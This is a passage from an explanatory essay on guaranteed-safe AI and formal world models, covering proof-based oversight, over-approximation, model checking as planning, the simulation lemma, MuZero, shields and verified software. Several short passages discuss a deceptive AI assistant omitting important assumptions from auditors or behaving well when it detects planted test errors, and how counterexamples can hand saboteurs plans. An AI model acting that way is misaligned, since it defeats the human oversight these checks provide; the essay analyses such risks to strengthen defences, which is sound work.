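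One remedy is to find shorter statements that cover more of a model's behavior. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that a single class invariant, a property that holds throughout a whole module of a program, can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions and so make review manageable. In a model of a power grid, "the power flowing into a junction, minus losses, equals the power flowing out" could serve the same purpose. But a short statement can be true and still fail to rule out most errors. In one test the paper describes, AI-written conditions on functions' outputs caught one in eight real bugs from a collection of Java projects.

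How long a world model has to be depends on what people want to prove with it, and commenters disagreed most about this in the online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. One commenter thought people very likely couldn't build a readable model that predicts the world as well as a highly capable AI does, even with vast amounts of AI labour. A defender of the plan replied that the model only has to predict the variables in the safety specification, and only for actions the AI might take. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. The first commenter answered that almost anything can influence a safety variable, so predicting a few of them well may be as hard as predicting everything.

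The defender's examples are convincing for narrow claims, such as that an AI never communicates outside an approved channel. The critic replied that conventional tools can already check many such claims, so a new world model has to be useful for harder ones. The defender suggested a detailed model of the human body, which could show whether a new chemical is harmful to swallow even if the AI that designed it knows many things the model leaves out. That seems a fair example of a model that is useful but far from complete. It would also be enormous, and no single expert could audit it.

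### Directing people's attention

ARIA has changed its answer to the problem of size. In its 2024 thesis, it called for teams of people to audit the mathematical models themselves, which AI "copilots" would help write under expert supervision. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA expects AI agents to produce far more than people can read, and proposes that people concentrate on specifications and the assumptions around them while machines check the rest.

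For example, AI agents might write a 200,000-line formal model of a town's power grid and prove that the failure of one power line never causes a blackout. A proof checker can confirm every step and list the assumptions the proof depends on. There are perhaps 40, including the capacity of each power line, the highest possible demand, and that two power lines never fail at the same time. A person who would never finish reading the model can read 40 assumptions in an afternoon, and someone who remembers the last big storm may object that two power lines can fail together.

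Since even 40 assumptions can be hard to judge, ARIA is funding tools that find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and that direct people's attention to where it is most needed. It also wants systems to keep comparing the model with observations while they run. If the observations stop fitting the model, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends switching to a more cautious backup controller. These comparisons can catch mistakes that every auditor missed, if the mistakes show up in the observations before they do harm.

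One objection is that people then have to trust whatever selects what they see. If the proof rests on 4,000 assumptions instead of 40, an AI may have to choose which ones an expert should review, and a mistaken or deceptive AI could leave out an important one. ARIA partly accepts this objection. It assumes that AI agents can do much of the work "without needing to be blindly trusted", but says that how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

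Current systems are not reliable enough to trust without checking. *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026) describes a system that tests a written specification against a program and edits the specification where they disagree. An expert who checked 30 of its edits found that five had introduced incorrect claims. The system's verdicts were correct in 93 out of 120 cases for the original specification and 109 out of 120 for the final version. The expert had access to AI-prepared assessments, so even this check was not fully independent of AI.

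The objection applies to some kinds of help more than others. If an AI reports that the grid fails when a storm takes down both lines, an engineer can check by running that case through the model, regardless of whether the AI was honest or why it chose that example. But the engineer has no comparable way to check a report that the other 3,960 assumptions are fine. Tools that search for faults therefore require less trust than tools that are meant to confirm a model is sound, and a list that comes straight from a proof checker requires no trust in the AI's judgement. Fault-finding tools may also counteract people's habit of stopping at the first case that works. Siu and colleagues recommend testing similar aids, such as showing example runs, or asking people which of several specifications is valid instead of whether a particular one is.

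Auditors could measure how well an AI assistant directs their attention by planting mistakes in a world model and counting how many the assistant points out. They would have to hide the test, since a deceptive assistant could behave well whenever it noticed that the mistakes were planted. They would also learn only about the kinds of mistake they had thought to plant. Omissions are especially hard to cover, because a proof checker lists the assumptions that a proof uses, and that list will not include a gas hose that nobody put in the model.

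## Why proving safety and planning ask different things of a model

A model of the grill that omits the gas hose can make a safety proof worthless, but the omission hardly matters to a cook planning dinner, because hoses seldom crack. The third premise requires a model that is good for proofs and poor for plans, such as one that gives a wide range for the igniter's failure rate. Whether a formal model fits this description depends mostly on how precise it is.

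### A store that must never run out

Suppose a store must never run out of bread. It restocks at the start of every hour, and customers buy between 0 and 2 units an hour (a unit could be a hundred loaves). A manager who knows only this range has to start each hour with 2 units. The proof that the store never runs out is simply that demand never exceeds the 2 units on the shelf. Knowing that demand peaks at noon would not make the proof stronger.

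The manager then buys a forecast that averages 1 unit, ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 and is never wrong by more than 0.2. Now it is enough to stock the forecast amount plus 0.2, as in these four hours:

| Forecast | Possible demand | Stock needed with the forecast | Stock needed with only the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
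| 1.8 | 1.6 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Average: 1** | | **1.2** | **2** |

The average stock falls by 40%. If real demand also averages 1 unit, leftover bread falls from 1 unit an hour to 0.2.

The range was enough to prove safety. The forecast produced the saving but does nothing for safety. If anything, it makes the proof easier to challenge, because the proof now also depends on the error limit of 0.2. If demand exceeded the forecast by 0.3 in even one hour, customers would go without bread.

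### Models that allow too much

The range is an over-approximation, meaning it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. Demand might never reach 2 units at three in the morning, but the range allows it. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) contrasts this with an under-approximation, which contains only behaviours the real system has but may miss some.

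A safety proof shows that *no* behaviour leads to harm, while a plan relies on *some* behaviour that reaches the goal. This difference matters when a model is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every real behaviour and some impossible ones. A safety proof about such a model also holds for the real system, but a plan may rely on one of the impossible behaviours. For example, a floor plan with some of the walls missing shows every real route through a building and some that are blocked. If it shows no route from the street to the vault, a guard can be sure that none exists, but a burglar who finds a route on it may still run into a wall. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (2012) uses both facts. If a simplified model contains no plan, neither does the detailed one, but any plan found in the simplified model still needs checking against the detailed one.

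Dalrymple and colleagues include over-approximation in their definition of guaranteed-safe AI. They say the world model should, where feasible, "conservatively" over-approximate every effect that matters to the specification. They suggest modelling people with sets of possible behaviours, which serve the same purpose as the store manager's range of demand.

Suppose a worker in a warehouse can move at most 1.5 metres in any direction in the next second. A robot that stays further away than this, allowing for its own movement, cannot hit the worker during that second, wherever the worker is going. The same model would be nearly useless to an AI trying to talk the worker into opening a locked door, because the model is consistent with the worker either agreeing or refusing. A model that accurately predicted people's responses to requests would be much more useful for manipulation, so the risk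 of dual use is a good reason to model people coarsely.

### A controller with two models

Engineers have built machines that divide the work in this way. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, describe a controller that keeps two models of the same system:

- Safety model: x′ = Ax + Bu + d, where d can be anything in a fixed set W
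- Learned model: x′ = Ax + Bu + O(x, u)

Here x is the current state, such as the temperature of a room; u is the action, such as the amount of heating; and x′ is the next state. A and B are fixed matrices. The set W contains every error that the formula Ax + Bu can make, and O is a correction that the controller learns from measurements. At each step, the controller looks for the actions that minimize its objective in the learned model, but considers only actions that keep the safety model within its limits for every error d in W.

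In a test room at Berkeley, the controller used up to 30% less energy on warm days and up to 70% less on cooler days than the existing thermostat control. Aswani and colleagues also used it to fly a small four-propeller helicopter. When they deliberately made the learning unstable, so that the learned model became wrong, the controller still kept the helicopter from crashing into the ground. Most of the improvement in performance came from the learned model, but the guarantee did not depend on it.

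This is close to what supporters of formal world models hope for, but it requires a safety model that leaves the controller more than one option. Many heating schedules keep a room within its temperature limits, so a learned model can look for the cheapest. In the bread store, the range rules out every stock level below 2 units, so a forecast that isn't used in the proof saves nothing. To get the 40% saving, the manager has to trust the forecast's error limit.

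### Counterexamples as plans

The argument against separating safety proofs from planning starts with the verifier. A common kind of verifier is a model checker, a program that explores the states a formal model can reach. If a property holds in all of those states, the checker confirms it. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to a violation.

Suppose someone gives a model checker the three equations for the grill and asks it to prove that the meat never comes out medium. The property is false, so the model checker returns a counterexample: connect the gas, turn the knob to medium, put the meat on and press the igniter. These steps are a plan for cooking the meat medium. *Planning as Model Checking* (Giunchiglia and Traverso, 2000) is an introduction to this approach. The user sets the safety property to the negation of the goal (*Explainable Planning*, 2017),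 so a counterexample is a plan, and a successful proof means that no plan exists.

*GRAVITAS* (2019), a framework for autonomous systems, uses a model checker called PAT as its planner. If PAT searches the model breadth first, trying all one-step sequences before any two-step sequences, and so on, the first plan it finds is the shortest.

The earlier power grid example showed that a failed safety proof can give a saboteur a plan of attack. Planning as model checking shows that the problem is more general. Without waiting for a safety proof to fail, anyone with the model and the verifier can enter any goal and ask for a proof that it is unreachable. If that proof fails, it can give them a plan for reaching the goal. Writing the safety specification more carefully does not prevent this.

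Over-approximation offers limited protection, because a counterexample found in the model may be impossible in the real system. But some plans succeed whatever happens. *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, by Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, presents a procedure for models where an action can have several possible results. It finds a plan of this kind if one exists.

Stocking 2 units of bread every hour is a plan of this kind, and it follows from the range alone. Cutting both power lines that supply a town is another. The saboteur only needs to know that the town has two lines, because losing both causes a blackout at any level of demand. A coarse model therefore makes plans that depend on fine detail harder to find than crude ones, and a crude plan may be enough to destroy something.

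### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, gives a more general reason to doubt that a precise model can help only the verifier. They were analyzing a learning algorithm and needed to know how accurate a model of an unknown environment had to be before the algorithm could use it to find a nearly optimal policy.

The value of a policy is the total reward an agent can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less. Each step into the future multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ, such as 0.9. Let V be a policy's value in the real world and V̂ its value in the model. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma in this form:

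|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The first error, ε_R, is the most the model can be wrong about the expected reward in any state. The second, ε_T, is, for a given state, the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities of each possible next state.

Suppose a model of the grill predicts a flame with probability 0.91, but the true probability is 0.90. It then predicts no flame with probability 0.09 instead of 0.10, so the two errors add up to 0.02. If no other state has a larger error, the rewards are exact, and γ is 0.9, then the bound is 0.9 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.01), or 0.9. The highest possible value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. The model therefore gives the value of every policy to within 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 10.

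A planner picks the policy with the highest value in the model. At worst, the model undervalues the best policy by 0.9 and overvalues the chosen one by 0.9, so the planner loses at most 1.8 by relying on it. Lobel and Parr also prove a tighter bound, which reduces the 0.9 to about 0.83 and the planner's maximum loss to about 1.65. They show that no formula based on the same two errors can give an even tighter bound on the error in a policy's value.

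The lemma matters for dual use because ε_T doesn't depend on the agent's goal. If the model's probabilities are accurate for every action in every state, a verifier can use them to calculate the risk of a gas leak, and a planner can use them to pursue any goal whose rewards it knows. A model accurate enough to evaluate every policy is also accurate enough for a planner to choose a good one, whether or not the model is written in a readable language.

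Two kinds of safety proof can use a less complete model. A proof about one fixed policy needs a model that is accurate only for the states and actions that policy reaches, and *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) proves a version of the lemma for this case. If a robot cook only ever presses the igniter and turns the knob, the model can leave out what happens when somebody pours kerosene on the grill. The proof is still sound, but a planner can't use the model to predict what pouring kerosene would do.

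A proof can also use a very inaccurate model, as long as the errors all make the world look more dangerous than it is. Suppose one cooking policy leaves gas flowing once in 9,000 attempts and another once in a billion. An over-approximation might give a bound of 1 in 8,000 for both. That bound is enough to approve either policy, but it gives no reason to prefer the safer one. The simulation lemma is not useful here because it requires errors to be small in both directions.

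The lemma shows that such an accurate model is sufficient for good planning, but not that it is necessary. Much later research has shown that planners can often do without one.

### Planning without an accurate description

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model for planning should be accurate only about what affects the agent's decisions. Planning algorithms commonly work by looking one step ahead. They take the expected immediate reward and add the discounted value of the state that follows:

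expected value of r + γv(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and v is a function that assigns a value to each state. A model is *value equivalent* to the real world, for chosen sets of policies and value functions, if this calculation gives the same result in both, even if the model is wrong about everything else.

For example, suppose a robot cook earns rewards only for good steaks, and leaving the gas on after dinner does not affect later steaks. The states with the gas on and off then have the same value, so a value-equivalent model can treat them as one. The robot can plan its steaks perfectly with this model, but a verifier cannot use it to bound the risk of a gas leak because it does not represent whether the gas is on.

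Grimm and colleagues also calculate how much freedom value equivalence leaves a model. A full table of transition probabilities for 100 states and 4 actions contains 39,600 numbers that can vary independently. If the model has to match the world for only 10 independent value functions under 4 independent policies, as many as 36,000 degrees of freedom can remain. Adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of acceptable models until, with 100 independent value functions, only the true model is left.

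That last result agrees with the simulation lemma. A model that works for every goal must describe the world accurately, so it will be useful to verifiers too, but a model for one goal can describe the world very poorly. Likewise, a model built to bound one kind of harm can be accurate about that harm and wrong or vague about everything a planner would use.

MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, is the best-known system that learns a model of roughly this kind. It reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model instead of the actual rules. In training, the model learns to predict rewards, the moves the program's search selects and how well the game will go, but it does not have to predict the next picture on the screen.

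To find out what such a model contains, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero on five games, along with a decoder that turns the model's internal states into pictures. In Go, the pictures stayed accurate for several moves ahead but were blurred after twenty. In Breakout, a video game in which the player has to keep a ball in the air, the pictures left out the ball. In Ms. Pacman, the ghosts were blurred. In Gomoku, a game of five in a row, the program's search included placing stones on occupied points and playing on after one side had won.

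Guei and colleagues found that MuZero plays well despite these errors partly because its search averages estimates over many imagined sequences of moves. In Go, some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out. But averaging has limits, and in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search grew to thousands of imagined moves per turn.

Training the model to produce pictures made little difference to how well the program played. The average score in Breakout was 359 with the decoder and 383 without it, and in Pong 19.7 and 20.1. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that the extra training also left MuZero's performance relatively unchanged but made its model more faithful to the game. These results lend some support to the claim about dual use, since they show that a model can become a better description of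 the game without making the agent much better at playing it. However, a more faithful neural network is still far from being a model that people can audit.

MuZero's model also has weaknesses as a tool for planning. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's predicted rewards with the actual rewards in three simple environments. The predictions were accurate over a few steps but got worse over longer sequences, even when MuZero followed its usual policy. They were also worse for action sequences that MuZero rarely chose.

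He and colleagues then let the program search the model without the learned policy that normally suggests which actions to consider. This failed completely in Breakout and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The policy normally keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. The training method may cause some of the model's errors. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that training objectives like MuZero's do not always lead to the correct model, and they propose corrections.

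Unlike a planner, a verifier needs accurate predictions of what happens after unusual actions, because a rare action can be the dangerous one. MuZero's model is least reliable for those actions, so a program can be world-class at planning with a model that would be nearly useless in a safety proof.

### What coarse models cost

Conversely, a formal model can help prove safety without helping much with planning, but only if it is coarse and overestimates danger. Such a model includes everything harmful that could happen, along with much that never will, and it gives a planner little basis for choosing among approved actions. A formal model with accurate probabilities for every action would help with both. The third premise therefore depends on which formal models people build, and experiments are needed to measure how much readable models help agents in practice.

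A coarse model makes the verifier reject some actions that are safe. Suppose a robot wants to pass a worker who is walking down the middle of a corridor two metres wide. If the model includes the possibility that the worker steps up to a metre to either side while the robot passes, every part of the corridor counts as dangerous. The robot then has to wait, even though nearly every worker would have walked straight on.

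In an extreme version of this, which robotics researchers call the freezing robot problem, a robot in a crowd judges that every way forward is unsafe and stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) points out that excessive caution starts well before a robot freezes. It cites one experiment in which performance got three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not freeze until the density reached 0.55. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) names two main sources of unnecessary safety interventions, uncertainty in the model and planning too few steps ahead, so the model is not always the cause.

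A shield uses a world model to block an agent's unsafe actions. In its classical form, it blocks any action that could lead to a bad state, however small the probability. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, note that this can mean blocking most actions. They also prove that if a small risk is permitted, no shield can guarantee safety in general without also interfering with some safe policies.

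The proof does not depend on the model being coarse. Suppose a delivery robot may cause an accident on at most 1 trip in 1,000, and a coin toss sends it down one of two roads. Each road has a shortcut that causes an accident 2 times in 1,000. A robot that takes the shortcut on only one road uses it on half its trips, so its accident rate is 1 in 1,000, which is within the limit, but taking both shortcuts raises the rate to 2 in 1,000. The shield can observe the robot on only one road per trip, so it cannot determine what the robot would have done on the other. To guarantee safety, it has to block at least one shortcut, even for a robot that would have used only that shortcut and stayed within the limit. The shield therefore blocks some safe actions even with a perfect model, and a coarse model makes it block more.

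Developers can reduce the loss by making the model less coarse. One standard method, which *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes, starts by checking a simple model. If the check finds a counterexample that is impossible in reality, the method adds just enough detail to rule out that false alarm, then checks again. In the building with the vault, each round adds a missing wall to the guard's floor plan, and after enough rounds a burglar could also use the plan to find a route.

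The value of extra detail to a planner depends on what the detail describes. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use recorded data to learn a set of possible probabilities for each action's outcomes, wide enough to contain the true ones with high confidence. They do this only for the parts of the environment that matter to the safety specification. Their shield allows every policy that is safe in the worst case within those sets and blocks the rest. The sets are wide when there are few samples, which makes the shield strict. As samples accumulate, the sets narrow and the agent recovers strong returns while the guarantee holds. In their experiments, a shield that relied on a single estimate of each probability could break the safety limit.

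With this kind of learning, what the robot cook needs for safety would stay mostly separate from what it needs for planning. The shield needs better data about the valve and the igniter, and most of that data is of little use for deciding how long to cook a steak. At the bread store, the two needs overlap, because demand determines whether the store runs out and is also what the manager most wants to predict. Every measurement that narrows the range of demand used in the proof therefore also helps the manager waste less bread.

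## What proofs against a formal world model deliver

A safety proof gives certainty about the world model, but confidence about the real world also requires evidence that the model is right in the situations the agent will reach and a way to respond when the model is wrong.

### One verification from start to finish

A driverless cart carries boxes towards a wall with a yellow line painted on the floor in front of it. Once a second, a neural network that nobody fully understands makes the cart speed up, hold its speed or brake. The engineers want a guarantee that the cart never crosses the line.

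Their world model has two variables, the distance to the line (d, in metres) and the speed (v, in metres per second). It assumes that full braking reduces the speed by at least 2 metres per second every second, that accelerating increases it by at most 1, and that the cart never speeds up by itself. The specification is that d never falls below zero.

The certificate is a single inequality:

d ≥ v²/4

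A cart that brakes at the weakest rate the model allows needs v²/4 metres to stop, so a cart that satisfies the inequality always has room to stop. A parked cart behind the line satisfies it at the start. When the cart brakes from speed v to a lower speed v′, it covers at most (v² − v′²)/4 metres, and the distance left is therefore at least

v²/4 − (v² − v′²)/4 = v′²/4

So braking never violates the inequality. For any other action, a small program computes the worst case one second ahead and blocks the action if the inequality would fail.

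Suppose the cart is 10 metres from the line, moving at 4 metres per second, and the network selects acceleration. In the worst case, after one second the cart would be moving at 5 metres per second with 5.5 metres left, and it would need 6.25 metres to stop, so the program blocks the acceleration. Holding the speed would leave 6 metres when the cart needs only 4 to stop, so the program allows that. A second later, holding the speed again would leave only 2 of the 4 metres needed, so a simple backup controller takes over and brakes. The cart stops at least 2 metres short of the line.

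The proof covers every possible journey without simulating any of them, and it contains no facts about the network. Certificates of this kind are generally called *barrier functions*, and ARIA wants its toolkit to handle them, among others. Nobody could write a barrier function by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid. ARIA plans to have AI do the hard part, searching for the certificate, and to keep the program that checks it small.

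*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls a similar arrangement the black-box simplex architecture. The advanced controller may take any action from which the simpler controller can still recover, so the verifier only has to check a couple of steps ahead. This partly answers the worry that proofs about complicated systems will hold only over short periods.

The guarantee still depends on the brakes working as modelled. If oil on the floor cuts the braking rate to 1.5 metres per second squared, a cart that starts to brake at 4 metres per second with 4.5 metres left will cross the line at about 1.6 metres per second. A monitor can compare the measured braking with the model and impose a lower speed limit when they differ. But it can detect the effect of the oil only when the cart brakes, which may be too late, so the engineers might have the cart test its brakes briefly on the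 way.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching the AI off when the model fails can be dangerous, for example in a moving car. For driverless cars, they propose backup systems with a narrower specification and a world model that assumes less. The cart's backup might assume a braking rate of only 1 and drive slowly enough for that rate to be sufficient.

### How long a guarantee lasts

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the highest chance of a model error at any one step and n is the number of steps, shrinks quickly for a machine that makes a decision every second. The cart takes 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes and 86,400 in a day.

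| ε | Guarantee for 1,000 steps | Guarantee for a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | about 0% |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 0.02% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 42% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 92% |

These are lower limits. The true chances may be higher, because the cart may well stop in time on an oily floor if it is going slowly. The formula assumes that ε is an upper limit on the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the most the engineers can claim is 1 − nε, which for 1,000 steps is 90% when ε is 0.0001 but zero when ε is 0.001.

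Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making guarantees more reliable by approving an AI for a limited period and then verifying it again. Shorter periods do not help by themselves. Ten periods of 100 steps, each with a guarantee of about 90%, give the same 37% overall as one period of 1,000 steps. The guarantees become more reliable if people use the new observations to correct the model between periods.

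The harder problem is determining ε. For a 99% guarantee over one day, the cart's engineers need an ε of about 0.00000012. To show this with 95% confidence by observation alone, they would have to watch the cart for about 300 days without seeing a model error. They would then also have 300 days without a crash, which would support the same 99% guarantee without a proof.

A proof is therefore most useful when evidence about the model is easier to collect than evidence about accidents. Engineers can test brakes on a bench thousands of times, on oil, water and ice. They can also reuse those results when they replace the neural network, whereas the old network's driving record is weak evidence about the new one.

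### Software that attackers could not break

Software suits this approach because the world model can be small. Dalrymple and colleagues write that, for a program that translates code from one language to another, the model need only cover the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can and cannot do.

The best-known result is the proof of seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. Its developers proved that its C code, under 10,000 lines, behaves only in ways its specification allows. This rules out crashes and whole classes of security holes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The proof took about 20 person-years and depends on the hardware and a small amount of other code working as modelled.

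The US defence research agency DARPA used seL4 and other verified software in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of the test vehicles was an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter. DARPA let a team of professional attackers start with control of the part of the helicopter's computer that ran the camera. They failed to break out of that part or to disrupt the flight.

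The proof showed that the kernel keeps programs apart if its assumptions hold. The attack tested those assumptions, since the attackers could look for one that was false. Their failure is evidence that the assumptions held, though only against one team and its methods. Such assumptions can fail in hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

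These results favour the claim about dual use. Separating the camera from the flight controls makes the helicopter much harder to hijack but no better at planning a route. The main obstacle has been labour, which ARIA's AI tools are meant to reduce. In May 2026 ARIA still had application money to allocate, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

### Two models of the same aircraft

For physical systems, the model must cover more than the computer. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues worked out its advice in advance, using a model that gives probabilities for how both aircraft will move. They assigned a very large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to disturbing the pilot. An optimisation algorithm then calculated the expected penalty for each piece of advice in each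 situation and stored the results in a large table. In flight, the system looks up the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

The optimisation needs probabilities to limit false alarms. A system that guarded against every manoeuvre an aircraft could physically make would sound the alarm constantly, and pilots would learn to ignore it. The table therefore leaves a small risk in unlikely situations, and the size of that risk depends on whether the probabilities are right.

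Jeannin and colleagues (2015) checked the advice against a second model without probabilities. In this model, the pilot can follow an instruction in any way that meets minimum requirements, such as climbing at a given acceleration after a given delay. For each instruction, they used a theorem prover to show that following it keeps the aircraft apart in a specific set of situations. They then compared these sets with a version of the real table and found situations in which the system gave an instruction that was not proven safe there.

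An engineer had to judge each of these conflicts, because the advice might be dangerous or the second model might allow flying that never happens in practice. The second model was not more cautious in every way, since its basic form assumed that the other aircraft held a steady course, while the probabilistic model let that aircraft manoeuvre.

Much like the Berkeley heating controller, ACAS X uses one model to choose good actions and another to rule out bad ones. But in ACAS X both models are formal, and people can read the assumptions of each. Kochenderfer's model was readable and built for planning, so being formal is not enough to support the third premise, that formal models help planning less than learned simulators do.

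### Bugs in the assumptions

A system can have bugs even when the proofs about it are correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Researchers had proved important properties of all three systems, yet some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

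Eleven of the bugs were in the code that connected the verified part to the operating system, network and disk. Three were in specifications, and two in the tools that ran the verification. None were in the verified protocols, where such systems usually have their most difficult bugs.

That is a good result for the proofs, but it is also a warning about everything around them. The eleven bugs were in the connecting code, which did not behave as the proof assumed. This suggests that auditors should start with the interface between a verified program and the rest of the machine, where an hour's work would probably have found more bugs than an hour spent rereading the proof.

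### A perfect score on the wrong positions

Testing a world model can miss important errors too. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies code world models that planners use to play board games. Developers commonly accept such a model once it predicts every move correctly in a sample of random games. "Verified" here means that the model passed this test, not that anyone proved it correct.

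The main experiment used a small chess variant in which each player tries to capture the other's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals survive for 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Games between random players seldom last that long, so the rule decided only 76 of 3,000 (2.5%). It decided about half of the games between competent players.

To measure how much the missing rule weakens play, Aguilar Martín hand-wrote a version of the game without it and gave it to a planner, which played against the same planner with the correct rules. The planner with the faulty model won 40.4% of 2,400 games, counting draws as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the correct rules. Yet the faulty model was right about at least 98% of the positions that the planner visited.

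Programs that a language model wrote from the incomplete rules did worse. Nine of the 20 passed the test, all because the missing rule never came up in their sample, and these nine won 34.5% of their games. They probably contained other small mistakes.

Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm from a rule that the test fails to notice:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

The expected loss is the drop in the win rate, here 9.1 percentage points, multiplied by the chance that the test misses the rule. The rule shows up in 2.5% of random games, so a test of N games misses it with probability 0.975ᴺ. With 20 games, that probability is about 60% and the expected loss is 5.5 points. With 100 games, the probability falls to about 8% and the expected loss to 0.7 points.

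The formula understates the problem because it covers only rules that never appear in the test. When Aguilar Martín raised the sample to 200 games, the rule was almost certain to appear, but all 40 programs from two language models still lacked it. Showing a model the correct result next to its own wrong one did not help. When the written instructions included the rule, the language model coded it correctly on the first attempt. For now, this is a reason to have people who know the subject write down the assumptions rather than rely on an AI to infer them from data.

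The program's score dropped below 100% on positions from skilled play, which exposed the error. Aguilar Martín also tried two checks on a second game, Beacon, whose model was wrong only about the final round. Random players reach that round about once in 65,000 games. A test of 2,000 random games found no errors in 8,156 comparisons, and a planner using the model then lost all 1,200 of its games. Replacing one of the random games with one played by a competent planner exposed four errors. A systematic search of the deepest positions found the fault after 17 positions, but Beacon is unusually easy to search. In most games, the number of positions grows too quickly for this method.

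These experiments measured wins, but their results also matter for safety proofs that depend on the error rate ε. Random players almost never reach the final round of Beacon, while skilled players always do. An error rate measured in ordinary operation may be far too low for an agent that searches for unusual opportunities, and a more capable agent may find more of them. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ is valid only if ε covers the states that this particular agent will reach.

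All of these checks also compared the program with the true rules, which Aguilar Martín had but which nobody has for a warehouse floor. For noughts and crosses, the comparison covered all 5,478 reachable positions and found no mistakes that mattered.

### Can anyone model the open world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs will not give strong guarantees against the most worrying AI threats any time soon. For example, engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not cause a software failure in the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This did not prove that the lander would land safely. On Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

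DNA synthesis looks harder still. Dickson thinks precisely predicting a new virus's effects on people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need initial measurements of the body, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likens one such proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

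Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a safety proof does not need a precise forecast. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would take much less work than simulating a body.

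The reply rebuts the claim that only a full simulation would do. It is a weaker defence of safe DNA synthesis in general, because getting into a cell is only one route to harm. Dickson had already mentioned another, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert the DNA into a human cell. Ammann also accepts that her broader plan for defending against dangerous viruses is beyond current abilities.

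Another of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot beats most human players. Ammann says that nobody has certified how large the error of that approximation can be. The robot's success therefore shows that a rough model can be enough for skilful play, which is what a planner needs, but it offers little support for a safety guarantee.

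Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee instead of making it false. They also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points seem right, but the guarantee may still be too weak to be useful.

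They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because MuZero plans very well with a model that is wrong about many of the situations its search explores. A dangerous AI might likewise succeed with a model that is accurate only about what serves its goals and that people could not read.

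In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives bridges as an example. Engineers have design rules that work for decades, and a computer could prove that a new design follows them. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with under 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. Another commenter objects that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agrees that current practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and says that proofs would have to cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries.

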